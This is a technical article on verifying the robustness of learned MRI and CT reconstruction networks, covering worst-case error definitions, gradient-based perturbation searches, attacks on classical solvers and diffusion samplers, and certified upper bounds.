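# Verifying the Robustness of Learned Reconstruction Networks to Adversarial Input Perturbations

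## Image reconstruction and the worst-case error

Image reconstruction is the computation of an image from indirect measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals that give the image's spatial frequencies, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-ray intensity remains after passing through the body along many lines. Software then computes an image from these measurements. For decades that software applied a fixed formula or solved a hand-designed optimization problem. Since the mid-2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to do this, and these reconstruction networks often produce better images, faster, from the same incomplete data.

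Researchers disagree about whether the networks are also robust. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, found tiny, deliberately chosen changes that ruined the output of several networks, and concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reported networks that withstood such changes at least as well as a classical method did. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, still saw no consensus. These groups did not all perturb the same thing or measure the same error, so comparing their results requires care with the definitions.

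### The inverse problem

Write the image as a vector x of N pixel values. The physics of the scanner gives a known linear map A, the forward operator, which sends an image to its m ideal measurements Ax. The data that reach the computer are

y = Ax + e,

where e is noise or a perturbation that somebody has chosen. The inverse problem is to get x back from y.

Undersampled MRI and sparse-angle CT are the running examples. In undersampled MRI, A is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that keeps only the recorded part of k-space, the space of spatial frequencies. Genzel and colleagues simulated this with images of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and a mask of 40 radial lines, which left 10,941 measurements, about one for every six pixels. In sparse-angle CT, A is the Radon transform, which adds up the image along straight lines, restricted to a small number of viewing directions. Their CT simulation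 had 60 directions and 21,780 measurements for an image of the same size. Clinical MRI is somewhat more complicated because several coils record at once, each most sensitive to the tissue near it. The knee scans used in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) were recorded with 15 coils.

The shortage of measurements is deliberate. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* that a high-resolution MRI scan takes long enough to burden the patient, and that the image blurs if the patient moves. In CT, every extra view adds radiation dose. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) also cite the cost of sensors in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*.

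With fewer measurements than pixels, some nonzero image changes z satisfy Az = 0. The kernel of A is the set of all z for which this holds. Since A(x + z) = Ax, the images x and x + z have identical measurements, and no method that uses only the measurements can tell them apart. The kernel has at least N − m dimensions, which is 54,595 out of 65,536 in the MRI simulation. There, it consists of the patterns built entirely from frequencies that the mask skips. In CT, A also shrinks some image changes almost to zero, so undoing A magnifies any noise in those directions.

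Reconstruction works even though A has a kernel, because most patterns in the kernel look nothing like anatomy. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, classify problems by how much the plausible images that fit the same data differ from one another. They call sparse-angle CT and undersampled MRI "identifiable" because prior knowledge about images leaves essentially one plausible answer. Limited-angle CT, which lacks a whole range of viewing directions, leaves several plausible images. Identifiability is a matter of degree, however, and a harsher undersampling mask makes an MRI problem less identifiable.

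### Where the methods get their prior knowledge

Total-variation (TV) minimization needs no training images. Among the images whose ideal measurements lie within a tolerance of y, it selects the one with the smallest total variation, which is the total size of the brightness jumps between neighbouring pixels. The result tends to consist of flat patches with few edges. If the true image is of this kind and A is suitable, the reconstruction error is provably at most a constant times the size of the noise. Genzel and colleagues chose TV minimization as their benchmark because of this guarantee. Related methods look for images with few large coefficients in another representation, such as wavelets. Hospitals commonly use sparsity-based methods like these for MRI.

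A post-processing network begins with a crude classical reconstruction. In MRI this is often the "zero-filled" image, made by setting the missing frequencies to zero and inverting the Fourier transform. In CT it is usually filtered back-projection, a standard inversion formula. A convolutional network, most often a U-Net, then removes the artefacts. Training on pairs of measurements and true images adjusts the network's parameters until the average difference between its output and the true image is small.

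Fully learned networks skip the crude reconstruction and also learn the step from measurements to pixels. AUTOMAP, an MRI network, is the best-known example. Their size makes them hard to train. A plain matrix mapping 10,941 measurements to 65,536 pixels has about 717 million entries, and Genzel and colleagues had to impose a special structure on it to make training feasible.

Unrolled networks put A to work inside the network. Starting from a crude image, they repeat a step such as

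xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − λ Aᵀ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

for a fixed number of rounds. The term with Aᵀ (the transpose of A) moves the image towards agreement with the measurements, and the last term is a learned correction by a convolutional network. Both the step size λ and the correction come from training. Heckel and colleagues count these among the best-performing networks for MRI; the end-to-end variational network, or VarNet, is the one that robustness studies attack most often besides the U-Net.

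Diffusion priors are learned from images alone, without a model of the scanner, so the same trained prior can be used with many masks and scan geometries. Training adds noise to clean images step by step and teaches a network to reverse the process. To reconstruct an image, an algorithm starts from noise and alternates denoising steps with steps that pull the image towards the measurements. The success of diffusion priors is less clear in CT than with photographs. Denker and colleagues cite a benchmark in which plain TV minimization was often highly competitive with diffusion methods. Many diffusion methods draw random numbers as they run, so the same measurements y can give different images. A worst-case analysis then has to fix the random numbers or pick one output as the reconstruction.

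### The definition

Let f stand for any of these methods, seen as a map from measurements to an image. Fix a true image x and a perturbation budget η, the largest size that a perturbation may have. The worst-case error is

W(x, η) = max ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ η.

The bars denote a norm, a measure of a vector's size. Because e = 0 is among the candidates, W is never smaller than the error that f makes on clean data. W also never decreases as η grows. Genzel and colleagues tried to compute W, while other groups used versions of the formula that differ in important ways.

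Antun and colleagues mostly looked for a small change r to the image, so that the network received y + Ar. Raj and colleagues object that this restricts the search to perturbations that some image change could have produced, and that it excludes errors in A itself. Their main example has two pixels. A keeps the first pixel and multiplies the second by a small number s, and f is the exact inverse, which divides the second measurement by s. With s = 0.01, a change of 0.001 in the second measurement produces an error of 0.1 in the reconstruction. A search over image changes would miss this instability, because a change of 0.001 in the second pixel produces an error of only 0.001.

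The objection is weaker for single-coil MRI. If the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve lengths, every measurement perturbation e equals Ar for some complex-valued image change r of the same size, and no image change of size η moves the measurements by more than η. The two searches therefore cover the same measurement perturbations. In CT they cover different ones, because A shrinks some directions far more than others.

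The worst-case error can also be taken over things other than input perturbations. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) describes perturbations of the sampling pattern, for example switching on or off the eight mask entries where the gradient indicates the most damage. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) holds the measurements fixed and takes the maximum over the realistic images that fit them.

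In *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) measure the error against the unperturbed output, as ‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖, and Antun and colleagues did the same. This measure doesn't require the true image, which real scans lack. (MRI studies usually substitute an image computed from a complete scan.) It also separates sensitivity from ordinary inaccuracy, but a method that returned the same image for every patient would have zero error. By the triangle inequality, this worst-case error differs from the one measured against the true image by at most ‖f(Ax) − x‖, the error on clean data, so the choice makes little difference for an accurate method.

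Most of the studies measure e by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so a bound limits its total energy. Buğday and colleagues instead used the ℓ∞ norm and capped the magnitude of each entry at 10⁻⁶. An ℓ∞ cap of ε on m measurements allows an ℓ2 norm as large as ε√m, or about 105ε for the 10,941 measurements of the MRI simulation. The same numerical bound can therefore allow a much larger perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm.

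Whether a reconstruction method counts as robust can depend on how the change in its output is measured. Auras and colleagues point out that total variation (TV) minimization is vulnerable in the ℓ2 norm but provably stable when the change is measured by agreement with the data and by a Bregman distance, a notion of difference tied to total variation. In their one-dimensional test, an attack visibly shifted the TV reconstruction, but every jump stayed in place and kept its direction. However, a Bregman distance can be zero between two different images, so a guarantee in those terms may be hard to interpret.

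A perturbation budget can be absolute or relative. Buğday and colleagues' absolute budget of 10⁻⁶ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the raw data. Genzel and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues both divide the size of the perturbation by the size of the measurements, so a 2% budget means the same proportion for a bright scan and a faint one. An absolute budget makes more sense for a single scanner with a known noise level.

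### Averaging over images

W belongs to one image. To describe a method as a whole, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, define the robust risk, the expected value of the squared worst-case error:

R(f) = E [ max ‖f(y + e) − x‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ η ].

Here y already contains random noise, and the expectation E is taken over images and noise. When η = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean squared error. Raj and colleagues start from noiseless measurements and estimate nearly the same quantity by averaging over a test set.

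The maximum is taken inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. A single perturbation shared by all images would generally do less harm. The average can also hide a large error. If 99 images have a worst-case squared error of 1 and one has 50, the mean is 1.49. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) work with probability distributions. They prefer to keep the distribution of images fixed and vary the distribution of measurements given an image, which covers both unfamiliar noise and an inaccurate A. They limit the average change over the data, so the worst case may involve large changes to the measurements of a few images and none to those of most others.

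### No boundary to cross

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, and its intuitions apply poorly to image reconstruction. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it pushes an input across the decision boundary between two classes, so the distance to that boundary is a natural measure of robustness. Reconstruction has no such boundary because its output is an image that varies continuously, and somebody has to decide how large an error is too large. Studies of reconstruction therefore tend to plot error against perturbation size rather than report an attack success rate, as a classifier study would.

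Antun and colleagues found the fragility of reconstruction networks paradoxical because stable, accurate methods that depend continuously on the data exist for MRI, whereas a classifier that decides whether an image contains a cat has to jump between answers somewhere. Genzel and colleagues drew the more optimistic inference that the fragility of classifiers gives no strong reason to expect the same of reconstruction networks. But continuity alone guarantees little, because robustness depends on how much a method magnifies perturbations. The two-pixel inverse above is continuous and still magnifies some of them a hundredfold. Krainovic and colleagues similarly interpreted most experiments up to 2023 as showing that the squared error grew roughly in proportion to the energy of the perturbation, with a constant "that might be large".

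### Worst cases without an adversary

Darestani and colleagues concede that an MRI scanner is a closed system and that nobody is tampering with the k-space data, but they give two reasons to study worst-case errors anyway. First, real faults such as failing coils, a drifting magnet and patient movement also perturb the measurements. Second, a bound on the worst-case error would cover every fault within the perturbation budget, including those nobody thought to simulate.

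The second and stronger reason is that many real faults are not small. If 15 coils carried equal energy, losing one would change the measurements by about 26% of their norm, whereas Genzel and colleagues used 8% for one of their stronger attacks on simulated MRI. A worst-case result for perturbations of a few per cent therefore does not cover the loss of a coil.

In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues argue that damaging perturbations are not isolated points. They prove that, under certain conditions, whole balls of perturbations cause bad reconstructions, so random noise has a nonzero probability of landing in one. They also added each of 100 random noise images to a scan and picked by eye the one that most harmed an MRI network's reconstruction, which showed a false dark area. The probability of such harm from random noise may still be very small, however,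 and Genzel and colleagues found all their networks remarkably resistant to it. The worst-case error is an upper bound on the harm and does not measure how often it occurs, and Antun and colleagues themselves acknowledge that large statistical tests might show the artefacts to be infrequent.

### Lower and upper bounds

Researchers can bound the worst-case error from above and below, as in work on classifiers, because they cannot try every e within the budget. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) uses a verification method to obtain upper bounds on a classifier's error rate under attack and an actual attack to obtain lower bounds, since computing the exact rate is intractable.

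The worst-case error W is at least as large as the error caused by any single perturbation within the budget. An attack, meaning a numerical search for a damaging perturbation e, therefore gives a lower bound on W. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every perturbation within the budget, and a value proved this way is called a certified upper bound.

In the two-pixel example, the error is (e₁, e₂/s), so for s below 1 the worst case is exactly η/s. A search that altered only the first measurement would give η, which is a correct lower bound but a hundred times too small at s = 0.01. A proof that f never stretches a perturbation by more than a factor of 1/s gives the upper bound η/s. An attack on the second measurement reaches that bound, which confirms that it is the exact worst case. In a trained network, nobody can read the most damaging direction off the formula. A small error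 under attack may then come from a robust network or from a poor search, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

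## How gradient-based searches find damaging perturbations

A perturbation of an MRI scan has thousands of entries, and random choices of e rarely do much harm, so trial and error is a poor way to look for the worst one. Most attacks on reconstruction networks follow a gradient instead. For a fixed image x, the error depends only on e:

J(e) = ½ ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖².

The gradient ∇J(e) gives the rate at which J changes with each entry of e. By the chain rule it equals

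∇J(e) = Dᵀ (f(Ax + e) − x),

where D, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every measurement. D can have hundreds of millions of entries, but no software has to write them down. Backpropagation, the procedure behind network training, multiplies a vector by Dᵀ layer by layer, for about the price of a few reconstructions. Training differentiates the error with respect to the network's parameters. An attack leaves the parameters alone and differentiates with respect to the measurements.

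### Projected gradient ascent

The standard attack takes steps uphill on J and, whenever e outgrows the perturbation budget η, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ2 budget that means shrinking e to length η:

```
worst ← ‖f(Ax) − x‖,  e_worst ← 0
repeat R times:                               (restarts)
    e ← random vector with ‖e‖ ≤ η
    repeat T times:                           (steps)
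        g ← gradient of J at e                (backpropagation)
        e ← e + α·g                           (uphill step)
        if ‖e‖ > η:  e ← η·e/‖e‖              (projection)
        if ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ > worst:
            worst ← ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖,  e_worst ← e
return e_worst, worst
```

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the reconstruction method is an exact inverse, so the error is (e₁, e₂/s) and the gradient of J is (e₁, e₂/s²). With s = 0.01, a budget of 0.001 and a step size α of 0.001, a search that starts at e = (0.0008, 0.0001) has an initial error of size 0.010. The first uphill step multiplies e₁ by 1.001 and e₂ by 11. After projection, e is about (0.0006, 0.0008) and the error's size is 0.081. A second step and projection raise it to 0.0998, just below the maximum of 0.1.

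For a linear f with no error on clean data, this procedure is essentially power iteration, the standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. The restarts are needed because D changes from point to point in a trained network, and runs from different starting points can end at different local maxima. Genzel and colleagues ran their search from 200 random starting points for piecewise constant one-dimensional signals and from 100 for handwritten digits, but from fewer than ten for two-dimensional medical images and phantoms, where each run takes far more computation.

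The random start also solves a smaller problem, which arises in studies that replace x in J with the clean output f(Ax) to maximize the change in the reconstruction. At e = 0, both that change and the gradient of its squared norm are zero, so a search that started there would never move.

### Sign steps and Adam

The fast gradient sign method computes only one gradient. Auras and colleagues write it for reconstruction as

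e = ε · sign(∇J),

where J measures the change from the clean output and ε caps the size of each entry. The sign function comes from the ℓ∞ norm. If J is nearly linear over the budget, then J(e) ≈ J(0) + g·e, with g the gradient. When no entry of e may exceed ε, the product g·e is largest if every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g. Under an ℓ2 budget the same reasoning gives e = η·g/‖g‖.

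The linear approximation works poorly for image reconstruction. An accurate network has f(Ax) close to x, so the gradient of J at e = 0 is small, and the error grows mainly through curvature that one gradient does not capture. If the clean output is the reference, a single-step attack needs a random nonzero starting point to produce any perturbation. Withstanding such an attack is therefore only weak evidence that a network is robust.

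The multi-step version takes smaller sign steps and clips every entry of e to the interval [−ε, ε] after each one. Buğday and colleagues used 150 steps of size 10⁻⁷ under their cap of 10⁻⁶. An entry can go from zero to the cap in ten steps, so there are plenty left to change its sign. They altered only the real parts of the k-space values, partly to simplify the computation. Any damage this search finds is also possible within the full budget, but searching over the imaginary parts too might find more.

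A sign step also changes every frequency by the same amount. Most of an MRI scan's energy is in the low frequencies at the centre of k-space, so the change is tiny compared with the data there but may be large compared with the data at the edge.

Genzel and colleagues found that projected gradient ascent worked best with Adam, an optimizer common in network training. For each entry of e, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Entries with small but consistent gradients therefore move about as fast as entries with large ones, and the first step is practically a sign step.

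The step size of 5 was large. In the handwritten-digit test, a first Adam step of that size changes each of the 300 measurements by 5 and produces a perturbation e of norm 87, whereas the measurements have a norm of about 28 at most. The projection therefore shrinks e drastically, so the Adam update mainly sets the direction of e and the projection sets its length. This resembles power iteration more than gradient ascent with small steps.

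### A penalty or a budget

Antun and colleagues considered several ways to pose the search. One was to look for the smallest image change r that moves the output by at least some amount, but for a given amount there may be no such r. They also wrote down a version with a fixed limit on the size of r. In the end they maximized a penalized objective,

Q(r) = ½ ‖f(Ax + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2) ‖r‖²,

where p is either the true image x or the clean output f(Ax). The first term grows with the damage, and the second grows with the size of r and counts against it. Their algorithm starts from random values, climbs Q with momentum (each step retains a fraction of the previous one) and stops after a chosen number of iterations. The choice of p turned out to matter: for AUTOMAP, the fully learned MRI network, the two options produced visibly different artefacts.

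Q does not fix the size of the perturbation. To get a series of increasing perturbations for one MRI network, Antun and colleagues stopped the algorithm at several points in its search for the worst case. For two other networks, they let it converge. This was enough for their purpose of showing that nearly invisible changes could ruin an image.

The weight λ is an awkward substitute for a budget. Suppose that the method is linear, that the combined map from r to the output stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor σ, and that the clean output is exact. For a perturbation of size t in that direction, Q = ½(σ² − λ)t². Q grows without limit if λ is below σ² and is largest at r = 0 if λ is above σ², so no value of λ singles out a perturbation of 1%. In a real network, the error usually stops growing so fast at some point, which makes a finite maximum possible, but the size of the perturbation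 that reaches it depends on λ, the network and the image. Darestani and colleagues tried the penalized form, found λ hard to tune for a perturbation of a given norm, and switched to projected gradient ascent on the error.

Genzel and colleagues searched over perturbations of the measurements under a fixed budget, using the objective J, so the noise level was an input to the search. They could set a perturbation of 2% for every image and method, repeat the search at other levels, and plot the results as a noise-to-error curve. They could also compare each result with random noise of the same expected energy, which separates a method's worst-case weakness from its ordinary sensitivity to noise. Artefacts from perturbations of different sizes can't be compared in this way. The approach requires a separate search for each noise level.

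The two searches also apply the perturbation in different places. Raj and colleagues object that a search over image changes misses some measurement perturbations. This matters little for single-coil MRI but a good deal for scanners with several coils. With 15 coils and fourfold undersampling, as in the knee experiments of Darestani and colleagues, a scan has 15/4 = 3.75 measurements for every pixel. The perturbations Ar that an image change r can produce therefore span at most 27% of the dimensions of the measurement space. Noise that differs from coil to coil falls mostly outside that subspace, and the effect of an error in A may too.

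Antun and colleagues searched in image space because anyone can compare x + r with x and judge whether the change is visible. They noted that the same search could run on the measurements, and for AUTOMAP they added the perturbations there.

Their approach met a further difficulty in CT. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to r is Aᵀ times the gradient with respect to the measurements, so the directions that A shrinks become even weaker in the gradient. They had trouble finding a good step size and momentum for CT, and solved this by replacing Aᵀ with filtered back-projection. This strengthens the weak directions, but the resulting update is no longer the gradient of Q, so even a small step may fail to raise Q. A damaging perturbation found this way is still valid, because running the network on it shows its effect.

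Raj and colleagues used projected gradient ascent with momentum in measurement space for the final evaluation of their networks on test images. They also needed perturbations during training, but a full search for every training image in every pass through the data would have taken too much computation. So they trained a second network, G, that receives the measurements y and outputs a perturbation in one pass. Its training objective increases the error of f and penalizes perturbations that exceed a size limit. Such a generator is fast, but how harmful its perturbations are depends on how well it is trained.

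### Attacks on methods that solve an optimization problem

Antun and colleagues tested their classical benchmarks only on perturbations computed for networks. To find the worst perturbations for a classical method itself, a search needs the gradient of that method, but TV minimization has no explicit formula for f(y) to differentiate.

In principle, the gradient could be estimated with finite differences, by changing each measurement slightly in turn, reconstructing again, and recording how the error changes. The MRI simulation has 10,941 complex measurements, or 21,882 real numbers, so a single gradient would take 21,883 reconstructions. Darestani and colleagues rejected this approach as too computationally demanding. Software also exists for differentiating the conditions that the minimizer has to satisfy, but Genzel and colleagues judged imaging problems too large for it.

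A gradient-based search can also target total variation (TV) minimization if the solver is unrolled into a fixed number of iterations. One such solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), repeats three simple updates. The first fits the image to the data y, the second shrinks the brightness jumps and sets the small ones to zero, and the third adjusts auxiliary "dual" variables that push the image and the jumps into agreement. Backpropagation can pass through each update, so the unrolled solver behaves like a deep network without trained parameters, and the usual software can differentiate its output with respect to y.

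ADMM may need thousands of iterations to converge, and backpropagation has to store intermediate results from all of them. For a 256 × 256 image, the image, its horizontal and vertical jumps and the matching dual variables make 327,680 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes in single precision. Storing these for five thousand iterations would take about 6.6 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results within each iteration. Computing time also grows with the number of iterations, and numerical errors accumulate as the gradient passes back through them.

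Genzel and colleagues dealt with this by differentiating through a much shorter run, warm-started from good values of the image and the dual variables. In the one-dimensional tests, they used 50,000 iterations to compute the starting values and 2,000 for the run they differentiated through. In CT, the second run had only 20 iterations. For two-dimensional images, they also replaced the constrained form of TV minimization with an equivalent penalized form, because attacking the constrained form took too much computation.

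A short ADMM run gives an approximate gradient, particularly if the calculation treats the starting values as constants although they also depend on y. This can weaken the search, but the reported errors can still be sound because a separate, longer ADMM run computed the reconstructions. The attacks on TV minimization also used fewer gradient ascent steps than the attacks on the networks, with 15 instead of 500 in CT and 30 instead of 300 for the piecewise constant signals. If anything, this difference makes TV minimization look more robust than it is, so it cannot explain why the networks in that study appeared at least as robust.

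Darestani and colleagues avoided unrolling. Their classical method was ℓ1-minimization, which uses wavelet coefficients where TV minimization uses brightness jumps. They merged the reconstruction and the attack into one problem and minimized

L(u, e) = ½ ‖Au − (Ax + e)‖² + λ ‖Hu‖₁ − β ‖u − x‖²

over a candidate image u and a perturbation e within the budget, where H is the wavelet transform. The first two terms are the ordinary cost of ℓ1-minimization on the perturbed data. The last term lowers the cost as u moves away from the true image. The algorithm takes gradient steps in u and projected gradient steps in e, and each step in e moves it towards A(u − x), the change in the measurements that would make the wrong image u fit perfectly.

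After a few iterations they discard u, since it is only a noisy image, and run ordinary ℓ1-minimization on Ax + e to see what damage the perturbation does. Stopping early saves time, but it is also necessary when A has a nontrivial kernel, because L then has no minimum. Moving u a distance t along a kernel direction leaves the data term unchanged and raises the wavelet term at most in proportion to t, while the last term falls roughly as βt².

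The same procedure works for untrained networks such as the ConvDecoder. This method adjusts the randomly initialized parameters of a convolutional network until its output fits the measurements of one scan, then uses that output as the reconstruction, so it needs no training images. In the attack, the network's parameters replace u, and its misfit to the data replaces the ℓ1-minimization objective. Neither attack needs the derivative of the finished reconstruction, but the first stage optimizes L, a stand-in for the error, so the perturbation that is best for L may not be the one that damages the reconstruction most.

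### Gradients through a diffusion sampler

A diffusion method is harder to differentiate than TV minimization because it has many steps, which involve a large network and usually random numbers. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds on one such method, diffusion posterior sampling. At each step, diffusion posterior sampling draws a slightly less noisy image at random, then corrects it using the gradient of the mismatch between y and the measurements that the denoising network's current estimate of the clean image would produce.

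The measurements thus enter at every step and affect every later step. An attack has to backpropagate through all these paths. The correction already contains a derivative of the denoising network, so differentiating the correction requires second derivatives of the network.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, used a sampler that needs no second derivatives because it writes the measured data directly into the recorded part of k-space. But the sampler evaluated its network twice at each of 1,000 noise levels, or 2,000 times per image, while the unrolled network that Genzel and colleagues attacked applied its U-Net eight times. Storing the intermediate results of 2,000 evaluations is rarely practical. Software can store some of them and recompute the rest, which saves memory but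 slows every step of the attack.

When the sampler uses random numbers, the attacker must choose whether to maximize the error for one fixed set of them or the average error over many. Fixing the numbers makes the sampler an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient, but the resulting perturbation may work only for those numbers. If the attacker draws new numbers at every step, the gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the average error. Averaging over ten draws reduces the noise by a factor of about three but requires ten times as much computation per step. Keeping the worst result also becomes misleading, because it favours perturbations that were tested on an unlucky draw. To estimate the average error fairly, the attacker has to run the chosen perturbation again with fresh random numbers.

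Han and colleagues avoided these problems with a transfer test. They attacked two conventional networks, a U-Net variant and an unrolled network, and applied the resulting perturbations to the diffusion model. Perturbations of 1% of the k-space norm were enough to distort its images of grey matter. The test needs no gradient of the diffusion model, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because attacking that model directly might do considerably more harm.

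Newer work on diffusion methods addresses parts of the problem. *DIA* (2025) describes a projected gradient attack on deterministic inversion, which runs a diffusion model backwards from an image to noise so that the image can be edited. The attack accumulates the gradient step by step, and it avoids the difficulty with random draws because the process is deterministic. However, it targets image editing rather than reconstruction from measurements.

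To make the sampler more stable, Jin and colleagues add a small adversarial perturbation at every step. They push the current image slightly against the direction in which the denoising network would move it, evaluate the network at the perturbed image, and apply the resulting movement to the unperturbed image. Because this method perturbs an intermediate image and leaves the measurements y unchanged, it does not estimate the worst-case error over measurement perturbations.

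*Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) gives theoretical results on the stability of diffusion posterior sampling under measurement noise in linear problems, and identifies a vulnerability to outliers. This vulnerability is a reason to try more than one norm in an attack. Under an ℓ2 bound, a search can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few measurements and make them grossly wrong. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each measurement, so the same energy has to be spread over many.

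### What a repeatable search has to state

The attacks on reconstruction methods in these studies differ in almost every setting:

| Study | What the search changes | Size limit | Reference for the error | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | mostly the image | ℓ2 penalty, no fixed limit | clean output or true image | gradient with momentum |
| Genzel and colleagues | measurements | relative ℓ2 | true image | Adam, projection |
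| Raj and colleagues | measurements | absolute ℓ2 | true image | gradient with momentum, projection |
| Darestani and colleagues, trained networks | measurements | relative ℓ2 | clean output | gradient, projection |
| Buğday and colleagues | real parts of k-space | absolute ℓ∞ | image with a chosen false detail | sign steps, clipping |
| Han and colleagues | measurements | relative ℓ2 | clean output | Adam, projection |

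A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and where the perturbation enters. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) describes an attack on MoDL, an unrolled MRI network, with an ℓ∞ limit in the image domain. The network's input is a crude image computed by applying Aᵀ to the measurements. If such a perturbation contains frequencies that the scanner skipped, no change to the measurements could have caused it, so the resulting error is not a lower bound on the worst-case error over measurements.

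The budget also needs an exact formula. The pseudocode of Han and colleagues checks whether the perturbation's norm exceeds ε, but it rescales an oversized perturbation to a norm of ε times the norm of the k-space data. These agree only if the data have norm one. Raj and colleagues state that their generator's perturbations have a norm of at most ε, but their training penalty starts when the squared norm exceeds ε. With ε = 2, which they used for handwritten digits, the penalty starts at a norm of about 1.4.

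A report should also give the objective, the optimizer, the step size, the number of steps, the kind of random start and the number of restarts. These settings determine how thorough the search was, and a comparison between two methods is hard to interpret if one received thirty times as many steps. For an unrolled classical solver, the report has to distinguish the iterations used to compute the gradient from those used for the final reconstruction. For a diffusion sampler, it has to include how the search handled the random numbers and how many draws were used to compute each error.

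The result of an attack also depends on its access to the model. In a white-box attack, the search uses the network's own parameters and gradients, whereas Han and colleagues attacked their diffusion model using only the parameters and gradients of other networks. In both cases, the result is specific to one set of trained parameters and one forward operator, including the sampling mask, so repeating it also requires these.

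Published code can supply many of these details. Genzel and colleagues released a folder for each of five experimental scenarios, with configuration files, scripts for training the networks and finding the perturbations, and the software versions they used. Researchers could also publish the perturbations themselves. Anyone with the same network, image and forward operator could then confirm the reported error of a deterministic method by running a single reconstruction instead of repeating the search.

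## Why a search cannot prove that it found the worst case

No number of reconstructions can confirm that a perturbation is the worst one within the budget, because there are infinitely many others to rule out. Ruling them all out requires a proof, and there is a short one for linear methods.

### Linear methods

A linear method multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix H, so f(y) = Hy. Filtered back-projection is one example. If v is the error without a perturbation, the error with perturbation e is v + He. Krainovic and colleagues give an exact formula for the worst case under an ℓ2 budget η:

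max ‖v + He‖² over ‖e‖ ≤ η  =  min [ λη² + vᵀ(I − HHᵀ/λ)⁻¹v ] over λ ≥ σ².

Here σ is the largest singular value of H, the greatest factor by which H stretches any vector. The left side is a search over thousands of measurements, while the right side is a search over the single number λ.

Each λ above σ² gives an upper bound by itself. For every allowed e, λ(η² −‖e‖²) is zero or positive, so adding it to the squared error gives a total at least as large as the squared error. As a function of e, this total is shaped like an upside-down bowl whose peak height is the expression in brackets. No allowed perturbation can therefore produce a squared error above that height.

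Krainovic and colleagues use a known strong duality theorem to show that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the true maximum. Non-convex problems often have a gap between the two, but this one does not because the squared error is quadratic in e and the budget is a single quadratic constraint.

Take H = diag(3, 1), v = (0, 2) and η = 1. The squared error is 9e₁² + (2 + e₂)², and its gradient at e = 0 is (0, 4). A search that starts there moves along the second axis only. Because e₁ is zero, the first entry of the gradient remains zero at every later step, and the search stops at e = (0, 1) with a squared error of 9. The true maximum is 13.5, at e ≈ (±0.968, 0.25). To prove this, set λ = 9, the smallest value allowed:

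9e₁² + (2 + e₂)² + 9(1 − e₁² − e₂²) = 13.5 − 8(e₂ − 0.25)².

The right side never exceeds 13.5. The matrix I − HHᵀ/λ has no inverse at λ = 9, but the formula tends to 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 as λ falls to 9. A larger λ gives a correct but looser bound, such as 14.4 for λ = 10.

Starting at e = 0 is realistic, since Krainovic and colleagues start their attacks on trained networks there. In this example, a random start would almost certainly lead to 13.5, but the search alone would not show that 13.5 is the maximum.

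The formula also depends on the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed perturbations form a hypercube, with a separate constraint for every measurement. Maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. So even for a linear method, finding the exact worst case can be impractical under an ℓ∞ budget.

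### A network with three units

Most reconstruction networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, a) from a weighted sum a, or from close variants. Three such units are enough to defeat a search. Consider a network that takes 100 measurements and outputs one number:

f(y) = |y₁| + 50 · max(0, u·y − 0.9).

The term |y₁| uses two units, because |y₁| = max(0, y₁) + max(0, −y₁). The vector u has length 1 and is perpendicular to the first axis. Let the true signal and all measurements be zero, and let the budget be 1. The error caused by e is then f(e).

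The third unit outputs zero unless the component of e along u exceeds 0.9. Where it outputs zero, the error is |e₁| and its gradient points along the first axis. Each uphill step increases |e₁|, and the projection shrinks all the other components, so the search never reaches the region where the third unit is active. It ends at e₁ = ±1 with an error of 1. The largest possible error is about 5.01, from a perturbation with a component of 0.9998 along u and 0.02 along the first axis.

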